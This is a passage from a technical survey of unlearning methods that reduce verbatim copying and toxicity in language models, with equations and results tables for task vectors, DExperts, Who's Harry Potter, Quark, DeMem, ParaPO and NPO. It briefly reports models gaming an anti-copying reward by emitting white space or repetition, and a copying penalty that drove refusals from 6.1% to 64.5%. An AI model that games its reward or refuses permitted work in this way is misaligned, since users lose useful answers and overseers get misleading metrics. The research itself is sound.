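| *Pride and Prejudice* | 0.24 | 15% | 14% |

The similarity score compares the outputs of models fine-tuned on each book. Unlearning the first of the two Harry Potter novels damaged the second almost as much as the first, but damaged the less similar book less than half as much. Although LoRA widened the gap between the two novels, the second still lost a quarter of its score.

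The test gives more evidence about style and subject matter than about verbatim copying. The ROUGE-L scores were only about 0.2 before any subtraction, not far above the score of the MUSE model that had never trained on the novels, so Phi-1.5 was reproducing very little of the books word for word. A vector for a novel the model had memorized might or might not be more specific to that novel.

### Whole classes, half classes and random examples

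*Unmerge* includes a way to estimate, before any editing, whether a forget set can be separated at all. The method works with the inputs that reach each layer when the model processes the forget set and the retain set. For each set, it finds the few directions that account for most of these inputs. It then removes the effect of training along the forget set's directions, but removes less of it along directions that the retain set also uses. The exact solution of its objective scales the removal along each direction by

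$$g = \frac{1}{1 + \gamma + \rho\,\sigma^2}$$

where σ is 0 for a direction that only the forget set uses and 1 for a fully shared one, and γ and ρ are penalties for large edits and for disturbing the retain set. With γ = 0.25 and ρ = 5, the factor is 0.80 for a private direction and 0.16 for a shared one.

The separability score multiplies the share of the forget set's variation that its main directions capture by one minus the average overlap between those directions and the retain set's. The main tests used an image classifier with 100 classes. When the forget set was all the images of five kinds of tree, its main directions captured 63% of the variation and had an overlap of 0.73, which gives a score of 0.17. When the forget set was 2,500 images drawn at random from all the classes, they captured 28% and had an overlap of 0.75, which gives a score of 0.07.

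The edit could not selectively unlearn the random images. A model retrained without them still classified 85% of them correctly, because it had learned from the remaining images what such images look like. As the edit became stronger, accuracy fell on both the forget set and the retain set. By the time forget-set accuracy had dropped to the retrained model's 85%, retain-set accuracy had fallen by 13 percentage points. None of the other methods reproduced the results of retraining either. Two that train the model on wrong labels came closer to the retrained model's accuracy in some runs, but made it easier for an attacker to tell which images had been in the forget set.

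The tree classes were easy by comparison. Accuracy on them fell to 0.1%, while accuracy on the other classes stayed at 99.8%.

A third test used half of the images of each tree class as the forget set and the other half as part of the retain set. The retrained model classified 74% of the first half and all of the second correctly. *Unmerge* reduced accuracy on both halves to 67%. Yet the separability score in this kind of test was 0.17, the same as for whole classes. A high score therefore means that the examples share something that the edit can remove, but not that the edit will leave other examples that share it intact. Similarly, unlearning one Harry Potter novel also affected the next.

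The scores are also hard to compare across datasets. Some classes in a second image collection scored between 0.07 and 0.10, no better than random images in the first collection, but unlearning still worked well on them. A more reliable comparison is between a forget set and a random set of the same size from the same dataset.

### The test on a language model

*Unmerge* also reports a small experiment on Llama-3.2-3B, using TOFU's questions and answers about invented authors. The forget set had 400 answers about 20 authors. At first, the forget set behaved like the random images. Its directions overlapped almost completely with the retain set's (0.87 to 0.91), and the edit made answers about both groups of authors less likely at the same rate.

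The remedy was to remove the retain set's 1,024 strongest directions before looking for directions in the forget set. The edit then became selective:

| Model | Probability of the forget answers | ROUGE on the forget answers | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| Retrained without the 20 authors | 0.12 | 0.39 | 0.65 |
| *Unmerge* | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| RMU, a dedicated unlearning method | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.63 |

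This test is closer to verbatim unlearning than the image tests, because the model had been giving the answers almost word for word. The edit reduced the overlap to roughly the retrained model's level with little loss of utility, while RMU reduced it too far. However, this was a single run. The researchers also tuned *Unmerge* using the retrained model, which would not exist in practice, but ran RMU at its default settings. They had to multiply the edit by 64, far more than for images. The remaining directions contained little of what fine-tuning had changed, so the edit was mostly changing the model in new ways instead of undoing its training.

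### Do memorized passages resemble random examples?

The Challenge sequences include software headers, legal boilerplate and e-mails, and the main thing they have in common is that GPT-Neo memorized them. A method that relies on shared content would therefore have little to remove. *Unmerge* excludes requests to delete arbitrary individual records because memorization of single examples gives the edit nothing shared to remove.

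But there is far more to remove from a memorized passage than from a random image. A model retrained without the random images still classified 85% of them correctly, so the original model was already close to the goal. GPT-Neo 1.3B predicts Challenge sequences far better than unseen text. A passage also has many tokens, some in unusual combinations, which could give it directions of its own. Stoehr and colleagues unlearned paragraphs by changing 0.1% of the weights, which suggests that memorized text can be fairly separate in the weights, even if its topic and grammar are not.

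A novel is more like a class, since its pages share characters, places and style. That should make the whole book easier to separate from other text, but one chapter harder to separate from the next. The forget set therefore matters as much as the method. Subtraction suits a publisher who wants a whole series removed much better than a person who wants one paragraph removed from a long article.

Plain subtraction unlearned most of the 15,000 Challenge sequences with a small increase in perplexity, which suggests that scattered passages can be separated at least partly. The vector may have contained thousands of separate passages, or it may have captured a general tendency to recite memorized text, which would make memorization a broad behaviour after all, like toxicity. Gao and colleagues measured extraction only on the sequences they had used for fine-tuning, so their results fit both explanations.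 Building the vector from half of the sequences and measuring extraction on the other half would distinguish between them.

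## Can detoxification at generation time stop memorized text from appearing?

Some detoxification methods leave a model's weights unchanged and alter only how each token is chosen, usually with the help of smaller models. One such method, applied to memorized text, reduced verbatim copying to roughly the level of text the model never saw. On the books part of the MUSE benchmark, it also kept 95% of the model's utility, more than any other method that reduced copying. But it did much worse on news, and the memorized passages remain in the main model's weights.

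### How DExperts avoids toxic tokens

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, fine-tune two copies of GPT-2. The expert learns from non-toxic online comments and the anti-expert from toxic ones. At every step, the main model and both helpers process the same text, and a program combines their logits:

$$\tilde z = z + \alpha\,(z^{+} - z^{-})$$

Here $z$ comes from the main model, $z^{+}$ from the expert and $z^{-}$ from the anti-expert. The coefficient α sets the strength, and Liu and colleagues use α = 2 to reduce toxicity. Suppose the text so far is "My new neighbour is a" and only three tokens can follow.

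| Token | Main model | Expert | Anti-expert | Combined logit | Probability, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| friend | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 31% → 80% |
| teacher | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 19% → 18% |
| idiot | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | −0.5 | 51% → 2% |

The logit for "teacher" doesn't change, because the two helpers give it the same score. They should score most ordinary words similarly, since both were trained on the same kind of comments. To keep the helpers from making an absurd word likely, the program first discards the main model's least likely tokens, which together hold about 10% of the probability.

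With GPT-2 Large as the main model, toxicity probability on 10,000 harmless prompts fell from 52% to 13%. The perplexity of the generated text, measured by a larger GPT-2 model, rose from 25 to 32. Helpers based on GPT-2 Small reduced toxicity just as well, but perplexity rose to 38.

Without the expert, toxicity probability was still only 19%, but perplexity reached 52. Gao and colleagues found a similar pattern with weight subtraction, where clean text prevented most of the damage to fluency. Two other results are encouraging for unlearning, where forget sets can be small and the main model may be inaccessible. About 650 toxic comments were enough to match the strongest earlier method in the comparison, and the helpers also worked on GPT-3 Ada, for which OpenAI revealed only the 100 most likely tokens at each step.

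### Replacing the anti-expert

For memorized text, a model trained on the forget set can take the anti-expert's place. The simplest choice is a fine-tuned copy of the main model, the same copy that weight subtraction needs. If fine-tuning moves the weights only a little, the two methods nearly coincide:

$$z(\theta - \lambda\tau) \approx z(\theta) - \lambda\,\big[z(\theta + \tau) - z(\theta)\big]$$

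The left side is the output after subtracting a weight change. The right side subtracts the change in the logits instead.

This version therefore has the same difficulty with text the model has already memorized. Suppose the next token of a passage has a probability of 0.99, and fine-tuning raises it to 0.992. If there is only one alternative token, subtracting five times the change in the logits lowers the probability only to 0.97.

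Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, ran into this problem when they tried to make Llama-2-7B forget the Harry Potter books. Their starting point was the formula

$$v_{\text{generic}} = v_{\text{baseline}} - \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(v_{\text{reinforced}} - v_{\text{baseline}})$$

where $v_{\text{baseline}}$ stands for the original model's logits and $v_{\text{reinforced}}$ for those of a copy trained further on the books. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so only tokens that became more likely lose anything. They noticed that further training made almost no difference where the original model was already sure of a name. The formula could even backfire. If the original model ranked "Ron" above "Hermione" and the copy reversed the order, subtraction could make "Ron" more likely still.

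They therefore added a second step. GPT-4 listed about 1,500 expressions peculiar to the books, with generic replacements such as "Mystic Academy" for "Hogwarts". They replaced $v_{\text{baseline}}$ with the original model's predictions for the altered text. They then took the formula's top token at each position and fine-tuned the original model to predict it from the unaltered text. Because the formula only supplies training labels, the finished model needs no helper.

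A score for familiarity with the books fell from 0.290 to 0.007, and accuracy on common benchmarks dropped by at most about three percentage points. Without the replaced names, the score fell by no more than "a factor of 0.3", apparently meaning 30%, and the model still completed "Harry Potter's best friends are" correctly. Replacing names without the logit difference could match the low familiarity score, but it reduced accuracy more. So the logit difference, which is the part that resembles detoxification, helped but had little effect by itself. News paragraphs and software licences have far fewer invented names to replace.

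### Helpers that avoid the problem

The expert and anti-expert can also be two small models that differ only in what one of them has unlearned. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Offset Unlearning for Large Language Models*, combine them with a larger model as follows:

$$z_{\text{new}} = z_{\text{large}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{small, unlearned}} - z_{\text{small, original}})$$

The two small models start out identical, so the term in brackets is zero at first. Training then changes one of them, using gradient ascent or another unlearning objective, until the combined prediction no longer gives the unwanted answers.

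Huang and colleagues tested offset unlearning with a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 as the large model and 7-billion-parameter versions as the small ones. On TOFU, they adjusted each method until its answers about the authors to be forgotten overlapped with the correct answers about as much as a retrained model's did. With gradient ascent, the combined model kept more distant knowledge than the large model did when trained directly, scoring 75.0 rather than 52.3 on questions about real authors. But it lost more knowledge close to the forget set, scoring 41.0 rather than 51.2 on the invented authors it should remember.

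Ji, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives*, train a single assistant to do two things. It learns the forget set, and on the retain set it learns to give every token the same probability. The program computes

$$z_{\text{new}} = z - \alpha\,z_{\text{assistant}}$$

Subtracting the same number from every logit doesn't change the token probabilities, so ordinary text should be unaffected if the assistant model's logits there are about equal. On a memorized passage, the assistant doesn't have to predict the text better than the main model for subtraction to work. If both models give the right token a probability of 0.99 and there is only one other possible token, subtraction with α = 1 lowers the right token's probability to 0.50.

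The assistant consists of the first 8 of the main model's 32 layers, plus a small number of trainable weights. When the task was to forget a tenth of TOFU's authors, overlap with the correct answers about them fell from 98.6 to 42.6, close to the retrained model's 39.8. Ji and colleagues report no loss of utility, and their combined utility score stayed at 0.62. However, overlap on the authors to be remembered fell from 98.2 to 85.9, so the model lost some accuracy near the forget set. Offset unlearning did worse in their tests, with a utility score of 0.48 at best.

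Most of this evidence comes from short answers to questions. Huang and colleagues did not test for verbatim copying. Eldan and Russinovich tested whether completions revealed knowledge of the books, but did not measure how many words the completions shared with a particular page.

### Results on verbatim copying

The table lists the tests that compare a model's continuations with the original text. Extraction likelihood ranges from 0 to 1, and these papers report ROUGE-L on a scale from 0 to 100. The fourth column gives the score of a model that was never trained on the passages or had not yet been trained on them.

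| Test | Measure of copying | Before → after | Without training on the text | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 125M, contrastive decoding, α = 0.25 | Extraction likelihood | 0.202 → 0.089 | – | Perplexity 17 → 52 |
| GPT-Neo 125M, contrastive decoding, α = 0.5 | Extraction likelihood | 0.202 → 0.017 | – | Perplexity 17 → 158 |
| MUSE news, Who's Harry Potter | ROUGE-L | 58.4 → 19.7 | 20.8 | Utility 55.2 → 28.3 |
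| MUSE books, Who's Harry Potter | ROUGE-L | 99.8 → 18.0 | 14.3 | Utility 66.9 → 63.6 |
| Harry Potter excerpts, Ji and colleagues' assistant | ROUGE-L | 17.0 → 4.6 | 9.0 | Perplexity 9.8 → 10.0 |

The result in the last row looks the best, but it is the weakest evidence. Ji and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on the excerpts for only one pass, and a score of 17.0 means it reproduced little of them word for word. After the subtraction, the model overlapped with the books less than it had before training on the excerpts, so the method also removed too much. Its design suits memorized text well, but it still needs to be tested on passages that a model can recite.

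#### Contrastive decoding on GPT-Neo

The first two rows come from Dong and colleagues, who used contrastive decoding as a baseline for UNDIAL. At α = 0.25, contrastive decoding more than halved extraction, but the MAUVE score for text quality fell from 0.718 to 0.333. That score is little better than weight subtraction's and about half of UNDIAL's at a similar level of extraction.

Much of the damage may come from the formula. Dong and colleagues give two versions. One is $z - \alpha z_{\text{memo}}$, where $z$ is the original model's logits and $z_{\text{memo}}$ is the logits of a copy trained on the forget set. On unrelated text the two models predict almost the same thing, so with α = 0.25 the formula gives roughly $0.75z$. Shrinking all the logits makes unlikely tokens more common, so the writing becomes erratic even on unrelated topics. The other version uses ReLU and should avoid this.

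Another of their results supports this explanation. Their formula for differentially private decoding mixes the logits with a constant, which is equivalent to multiplying them by 0.8 at the weakest setting. This method doesn't use the forget set, yet it reduced extraction likelihood to 0.090, practically the same as with contrastive decoding, and had a higher MAUVE score (0.522). If Dong and colleagues used the first formula, contrastive decoding may have reduced extraction mainly by adding randomness. DExperts subtracts one helper from another, and Ji and colleagues train their assistant to be neutral on other text, so neither should have this flaw.

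#### Who's Harry Potter on MUSE

Lee and colleagues apply a simplified version of Who's Harry Potter during generation. They leave out the replaced names and the final fine-tuning, and work with probabilities instead of logits:

$$p_{\text{new}} = p - \alpha\,(p_{\text{reinforced}} - p)$$

This makes MUSE a better test of generation-time methods than the original paper. It also shows how a large coefficient can make up for a weak signal. For books, Lee and colleagues chose α = 256. If further training raises a token's probability from 0.99 to 0.995, the formula gives 0.99 − 256 × 0.005 = −0.29. A program has to treat a negative probability as zero, so the model generates a different token.

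The result for books also helps explain why weight subtraction barely reduced copying in the same benchmark. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the copy of the model in the same way for both methods, so it evidently contained enough information to identify the passages. That makes a poorly chosen coefficient or an implementation mistake a more likely cause, though a change in probabilities could also be easier to exploit than a change in weights.

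Knowledge of the books fell only slightly, from 59.4 to 55.7, while the retrained model scored 28.9. A long continuation gives the model many more chances than a short answer to depart from the original wording, and once it does, it may never return. This outcome might be acceptable to a publisher who objects only to copying, but not to somebody who wants private facts removed.

On news, the method also cut knowledge of the forgotten articles to 21.2, well below the retrained model's 33.1, and halved utility, possibly because the forget and retain sets are both BBC articles. Further training on some of them probably makes the copy more confident about the others too, so the subtraction penalizes both. The books test was easier in this respect because its retain set is a fan wiki rather than more novels.

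The privacy attack still succeeded. Leakage was +56.5% on books and +109.6% on news. The news figure is close to the maximum, so an attacker could recognize the forgotten articles by how improbable they had become.

### Banned words and exact copies

A simpler way to control generation is to forbid certain output. To prevent toxic output, a program can set the probability of every word on a list to zero. This stops the listed slurs, but it also blocks harmless uses of them, such as quotations, and misses harm expressed in ordinary words. Liu and colleagues give the example "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed", where the continuation to avoid is "her", a word that no list could reasonably ban.

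A filter against copying has to block sequences rather than individual words. It might compare every run of ten tokens with the protected text and choose a different token whenever the next one would complete a match. Because each word remains available everywhere else, this method suits memorized text better than a word list suits toxicity.

But a filter that blocks only exact matches lets near-copies through. Changing every tenth token leaves 90% of a passage intact with no matching run of ten tokens. The filter could even produce such a copy itself. After it forces one different token, the model's context still closely matches the memorized passage, so the model may continue with the rest of it.

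Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, show how much memorized text an exact-match check can miss. Given the start of one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 with 13 billion parameters produced the exact ending with a probability of 14.3%. Two slightly different endings had a combined probability of 21.5%, and one of them was the greedy output. A filter for the exact ending would not have stopped either of them. For some other sequences, the exact ending had no chance of appearing, but near-copies had a combined probability above 85%.

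For OLMo 2 32B, counting near-copies as well as exact copies raised the share of extractable sequences in a sample of Wikipedia text from 1.42% to 2.57%. Cooper and colleagues also cite Ippolito and colleagues (2023), who found substantially more memorization with greedy decoding when they counted near-copies.

Listing every variant of a memorized passage would be impractical, because with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token passage has more than a trillion versions with at most two substitutions. A filter can instead count the edits between the output and the passage, but it then needs a cut-off, and a loose one will also block quotations and stock phrases.

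Some filters judge the whole answer and replace it if necessary. *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) describes one for the TOFU benchmark that either gives a fixed reply or passes the correct answer through verbatim. When this filter misses an answer, the whole answer leaks, whereas changing the logits can still alter part of the text.

### What these methods cost

Running extra models slows the generation of every token. In Liu and colleagues' tests, GPT-2 Large took 0.094 seconds to write up to 20 tokens by itself, 0.186 with two small helpers and 0.334 with two large ones. Huang and colleagues point out that the relative delay shrinks when the main model is much larger than its helpers. *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic* (Dekoninck, Fischer and colleagues, 2023) reduces the delay by postponing calls to the models that need more computation, which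 then check several proposed tokens in one run. This is faster than producing the tokens one at a time. It removed up to 67% of model calls, so computing time need not rule the approach out.

The helpers must also split text into the same tokens as the main model, and the program needs access to the main model's logits, as *SoK* notes. Huang and colleagues warn that companies have begun to restrict such access. A company running its own model can avoid this problem, but an outside customer may not be able to.

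A more awkward problem is that the helper may hold the forbidden text. Dong and colleagues call this a significant risk, since a leaked helper would expose the material that someone asked to have removed. This risk applies to the copies used in contrastive decoding and to Ji and colleagues' assistant. A toxic anti-expert doesn't contain private details such as telephone numbers. Huang and colleagues say that their method stores no sensitive data for use during generation, because its helper learns to avoid the answers. A copy filter, however, needs the protected text or some fingerprint of it.

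None of these safeguards protects a model whose weights are public or stolen. Anyone who has the weights can run the main model without the helper or the filter and extract the passages as before. Eldan and Russinovich's original procedure instead changes the weights by training the model on the corrected predictions, which also removes the delay. Developers could do the same with the output of DExperts-style helpers, but the result would then depend on how well that training changes the weights.

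## Can rewards and preferences that reduce toxicity also reduce verbatim copying?

Training with rewards or preferences can reduce verbatim copying, even of passages that were not used in that training. Like the best detoxification methods, it changes the model's general behavior. It also suppresses quotations that users want, and it does not guarantee that any particular passage has been removed. To remove particular passages, researchers have adapted the same training objective to target a specified list.

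### How Quark rewards harmless text

Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, reduce toxicity by having a model learn from its own graded output. They repeat three steps:

1. Sample continuations of many prompts from the current model, and score each one with Perspective API.
2. Sort all the continuations collected so far by score, and divide them into five equal groups. Each group has its own marker, a special token that goes in front of the prompt.
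3. Train the model to predict each continuation from its prompt and its group's marker.

The model learns what text in every group looks like, including the most toxic. During generation, a program always supplies the marker of the best group. New samples in step 1 also start from that marker, so the collection improves from round to round.

For a prompt $x$, a continuation $y$ and a marker $r_k$, training maximizes

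$$\log p_\theta(y \mid x, r_k) \;-\; \beta \sum_{t} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}, r_k)\big)$$

The first part is ordinary training. The KL divergence in the second part measures how far the predictions have moved from those of the original model $p_0$, and β sets the penalty for this drift. Without the penalty, a model might score well by writing the same bland sentence every time.

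In GPT-2 Large, toxicity probability on 10,000 harmless prompts fell from 52% to 3.5%, while the perplexity of the generated text rose only from 11.3 to 12.5. On story prompts from a different dataset, toxicity probability fell from 61% to 1.8%. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, reached 4.4% on the first set with a perplexity of 14.3. DExperts reached 13%, but the two papers report different perplexities for the original GPT-2 Large, so the fluency of the two methods is hard to compare.

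Perspective API supplied both the reward and the final toxicity score, which favours any method that trains on its scores. Human raters saw a smaller difference, finding Quark's text less toxic than GPT-2's in 21% of comparisons and more toxic in 7%.

Quark could score samples by their overlap with the training text instead of their toxicity, but a model trained with a reward can learn only from text it generates. If the model gives every token of a 50-token passage a probability of 0.99, about 40% of its samples will depart from the passage. At 0.999, only 5% will, which leaves few good examples to reward. Sorting all the samples together could make this worse, because the best group might fill up with continuations of passages that the model never memorized.

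### Rewarding text unlike the original

Kassem (2023), in *Mitigating Approximate Memorization in Language Models via Dissimilarity Learned Policy*, introduces a PPO-based method, later known as DeMem, to reduce memorization. The model receives a 50-token prefix and writes a continuation. The reward increases as the continuation differs more from the true 50-token suffix. Ideally the model learns to change the details, so that "187 bob street" becomes "12 red street". Kassem applied the method to the three GPT-Neo models, training on 13,500 sequences from the Challenge set and holding back 1,500 for testing.

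Kassem tried three rewards. The first is dissimilarity, measured as 100 minus SacreBLEU, a score for shared runs of words. The second combines this with a penalty for high perplexity. The third uses BERTScore, which compares texts using another language model's internal representations of them. All three are used with a KL penalty like Quark's. Each cell in the table gives the average dissimilarity on the test sequences (higher is better), followed by the perplexity of the output.

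| Model | Overlap reward | Overlap and perplexity | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 125M | 82.8 / 5.3 | 78.3 / 4.8 | 67.7 / 4.0 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 72.1 / 3.7 | 52.0 / 2.9 | 53.2 / 2.6 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 71.5 / 6.1 | 80.8 / 8.6 | 61.8 / 4.5 |

Ozdayi and colleagues extracted 45% of Challenge sequences exactly from the 1.3B model, which gives a rough starting point for comparison. An exact copy has a dissimilarity of zero, so if Kassem's model copied about as often before training, its average cannot have been much above 55. In that case, the overlap reward's 72.1 is a clear improvement for passages outside the training data. The other two results are too close to 55 to tell whether they are improvements.

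Training was also somewhat erratic. The largest model's perplexity was higher after the penalty for high perplexity, 8.6 instead of 6.1. Kassem found that larger models changed in fewer passes over the data but sometimes lost more fluency.

Gradient ascent trains directly on the true text, so it doesn't depend on the model first generating something different. But it performed poorly on 128 sequences at once in Jang and colleagues' tests, whereas Kassem trained on 13,500. Kassem also chose the number of passes by balancing dissimilarity against perplexity, rather than by Jang and colleagues' stopping rule, so these results don't show which method removes more memorized text for the same loss of utility.

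### Is similarity the wrong target?

Bărbulescu and Triantafillou group Kassem's method with detoxification and debiasing. They object that Kassem's method reduces approximate similarity to the training text, whereas copyright and extraction attacks are more closely tied to exact reproduction.

A reward that penalizes similarity to the original text also penalizes verbatim copying, because an exact copy is the most similar text possible and so earns the lowest reward. Near-copies can also reveal private information. Kassem gives the example of a sentence with somebody's name, address and phone number, in which the model changes only the street name. The output is no longer an exact copy, but its SacreBLEU score is still 84.9 and it reveals the phone number.

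The objection is more convincing when applied to averages. Dissimilarity could average 72 even if 28% of the continuations were still exact copies. A similarity score can also miss a short secret, since an otherwise completely reworded sentence may contain the same phone number.

PPO may also leave the later part of a passage memorized, because it trains the model on its own samples. Once the model has learned to depart from the passage at the third word, it rarely writes the rest, so its predictions there get little further training. An attacker who supplies more of the passage might still extract the remainder. Kassem tried a related attack by adding the 100 preceding tokens to the prompt, and reports that the unlearning method still worked. The exact memorization score would test this more strictly.

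### Avoiding copying without writing anything useful

A model rewarded for not copying can earn that reward in unwanted ways. Kassem saw models produce white space or repeat the same words. A word-matching reward might also miss text copied in capital letters, a change that had already evaded other checks for memorized text.

A more recent example concerns copying from the prompt rather than from memory. In *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026), Qwen3.5-9B answered questions using retrieved documents. Training with a penalty for copying reduced the copied share of its answers from 38.8% to 11.8%, but refusals rose from 6.1% to 64.5%, and an accuracy score fell from 45.5 to 20.2. A model can easily avoid both copying and toxicity by refusing to answer, so tests of such methods should count refusals as well as copies.

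### Preferring a paraphrase

Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs neither a scoring program nor samples from the model during training. It uses pairs of texts, one preferred ($y_w$) and one rejected ($y_l$), and minimizes

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

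Here $\pi_\theta$ is a text's probability under the model being trained, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is its probability under the original model, and σ is the function $1/(1+e^{-t})$, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. When training starts, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. With β = 1, if the preferred text becomes twice as likely and the rejected text a tenth as likely, the loss falls to 0.05.

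DPO can be used for detoxification by training a model to prefer a polite reply over an insult. In *ParaPO*, Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025) use it against copying by training models to prefer a paraphrase of a memorized passage over the passage itself. To find memorized passages, they prompted each model with the openings of a million web documents from the Pile and kept the 16,000 passages that it reproduced most closely. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote the paraphrases.

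This training used none of the passages in their tests. The web test uses the Challenge set, and the book test uses excerpts from the BookSum collection. In both, a passage counts as extracted if its ROUGE-L score is above 0.5, so near-copies also count. For creative writing, Chen and colleagues asked for stories, poems and speeches, and measured the share of 11-token runs that also occur in the Pile. The last column shows how often the model could recite the opening of a public-domain book or poem on request. All figures are percentages.

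| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Web | Books | Creative writing | Quotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 33.4 | 15.6 | 17.3 | 26.5 |
| Gradient ascent on BookSum | 28.2 | 0.4 | 16.9 | 17.0 |
| Negative preference optimization on BookSum | 28.3 | 0.0 | 17.7 | 17.0 |
| Ordinary training on the paraphrases | 31.9 | 11.8 | 17.8 | 20.0 |
| ParaPO with random passages | 24.4 | 12.6 | 15.2 | 15.5 |
| ParaPO with memorized passages | 21.6 | 1.6 | 12.9 | 1.5 |

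ParaPO cut extraction from books by 90% without training on them. The two dedicated unlearning methods cut it slightly more, but they used those books as their forget set. ParaPO also reduced copying in creative writing by a quarter, while the unlearning methods barely changed it.

Gao and colleagues' results for weight subtraction left open whether a model has a general tendency to recite memorized text that training can weaken. ParaPO's results on books suggest that it does. Chen and colleagues also measured the loss on 10,000 web documents held back from training. The loss rose most on text that the original model had predicted best and changed little on most other text. Some of the well-predicted text may be boilerplate rather than memorized passages, but we would expect this pattern if ParaPO weakens recitation in general.

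The random passages account for about three quarters of the improvement on web text, so much of that effect may come from preferring a language model's style to that of web pages. On books, they account for only about a fifth of the improvement, and the memorized passages account for most of it.

After ParaPO, the model still reproduced more than a fifth of the web passages. In its creative writing, copied runs of five tokens stayed almost as common as before, while longer runs became rarer. Chen and colleagues suspect that the model starts to recite memorized text and then diverges from it after a long stretch. If so, ParaPO would help prevent the copying of whole paragraphs but not the leak of a phone number, which may take only a few tokens.

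Qwen2.5 7B improved less than Llama on web text, from 35.3% to 29.5%, but more in creative writing, from 15.1% to 10.2%. Qwen kept its scores for mathematics and reasoning, whereas Llama lost three to five points on tests of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning.

### Can the model still quote when asked?

ParaPO reduced Llama's ability to recite public-domain works from 26.5% to 1.5%. Many users would want a model to know the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*, so this is a serious loss of utility, and the tests of knowledge and mathematics do not measure it.

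To prevent it, Chen and colleagues added a switch to the system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation. The preferred text is the paraphrase in training examples marked "Copying: No" and the original in those marked "Copying: Yes". They also mixed in ordinary preference data to protect the model's other abilities. The table shows the results for Tulu 3 8B, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to follow instructions.

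| Version of Tulu 3 8B | Web | Books | Creative writing | Quotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 19.9 | 1.2 | 8.7 | 28.0 |
| Told not to copy, without ParaPO | 16.0 | 1.0 | 8.4 | 17.3 |
| ParaPO without a switch | 15.7 | 0.0 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| ParaPO, copying forbidden | 7.6 | 0.6 | 6.3 | 10.5 |
| ParaPO, copying allowed | 16.1 | 0.4 | 8.6 | 27.5 |

When copying was forbidden, the model reproduced far fewer web passages than a model that had only been instructed not to copy. But it recited almost as many works as before when copying was allowed, so the memorized text is clearly still in the weights. The switch therefore can't satisfy someone who wants a passage deleted.

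Forbidding copying also made the model less helpful. Its score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of how well a model follows instructions, fell from 32.8 to 23.9. With copying allowed, the score was 34.8. When the model was trained without the ordinary preference data, forbidding copying cut web extraction to 0.1%, but the AlpacaEval score dropped to 5.2.

Nobody had trained the original Tulu model specifically against copying, but its instruction training, which included DPO and reinforcement learning, had reduced web extraction from 33.4% to 19.9% and book extraction from about 16% to 1.2%. Yet it recited slightly more quotations on request than the base model did. General training for helpfulness can therefore greatly reduce unprompted copying without making the model forget the text.

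### Preferences against named passages

ParaPO is poorly suited to a request about one particular book, because it changes copying everywhere and may miss the passage in question. *SUV* (Xu, Liu et al., 2025) uses DPO for such requests. To build its forget set, it slides a window across 500 well-known books (3.46 million sentences in total), prompts the model to continue from every position, and keeps only the passages that the model reproduces closely. Models typically memorize only a few passages per book, so this filtering greatly reduces the compute needed for training.

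The model itself writes the preferred text, a continuation in another genre. To protect other abilities, Xu and colleagues compare the unlearning gradient with the gradient for ordinary training on unrelated text. If the two conflict, Xu and colleagues remove the conflicting part from the unlearning gradient. For example, if unlearning would move two weights by (1, −1) and training on unrelated text would move them by (0, 1), they keep only (1, 0). A second safeguard penalizes changes to weights that matter more to unrelated text than to the memorized passages. Xu and colleagues report much less verbatim memorization with a negligible effect on unrelated tasks.

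Zhang and colleagues go further and drop the preferred text altogether. Their negative preference optimization (NPO) treats every passage in the forget set as rejected and has no alternative to offer. If $r = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the passage's probability relative to the original model, removing the preferred half of DPO and rescaling the result gives

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\big(1 + r^{\beta}\big), \qquad \nabla_\theta L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2r^{\beta}}{1 + r^{\beta}}\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

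Gradient ascent lowers the same log-probability, but always with a weight of 1. NPO's weight starts at 1, because $r = 1$ before training, and shrinks as the passage becomes less likely. Suppose β = 0.1 and each token of a 50-token passage has become half as likely. Then $r^\beta = 2^{-5}$ and the weight is 2/33, or about 6%. A passage the model has mostly unlearned therefore has little effect on the model's parameters. As β approaches zero, the weight stays near 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

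This difference grows over a long run. Suppose each step of gradient ascent lowers a passage's log-probability by 1, so that it falls by 100 after 100 steps and by 1,000 after 1,000. With β = 0.1, NPO lowers it by about 29 after 100 steps and 53 after 1,000, so ten times as much training less than doubles the effect. Zhang and colleagues prove a similar result for a simple classifier whose forget examples have little in common. They show that the classifier's distance from its starting point grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps under NPO, but at a steady rate under gradient ascent.

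Slower divergence gives developers more time to stop training, but they still have to stop before the model degrades. NPO ruined the MUSE models when it had no retain term, and Dong and colleagues found that the quality of a model's text collapsed when they used NPO to push memorization very low.

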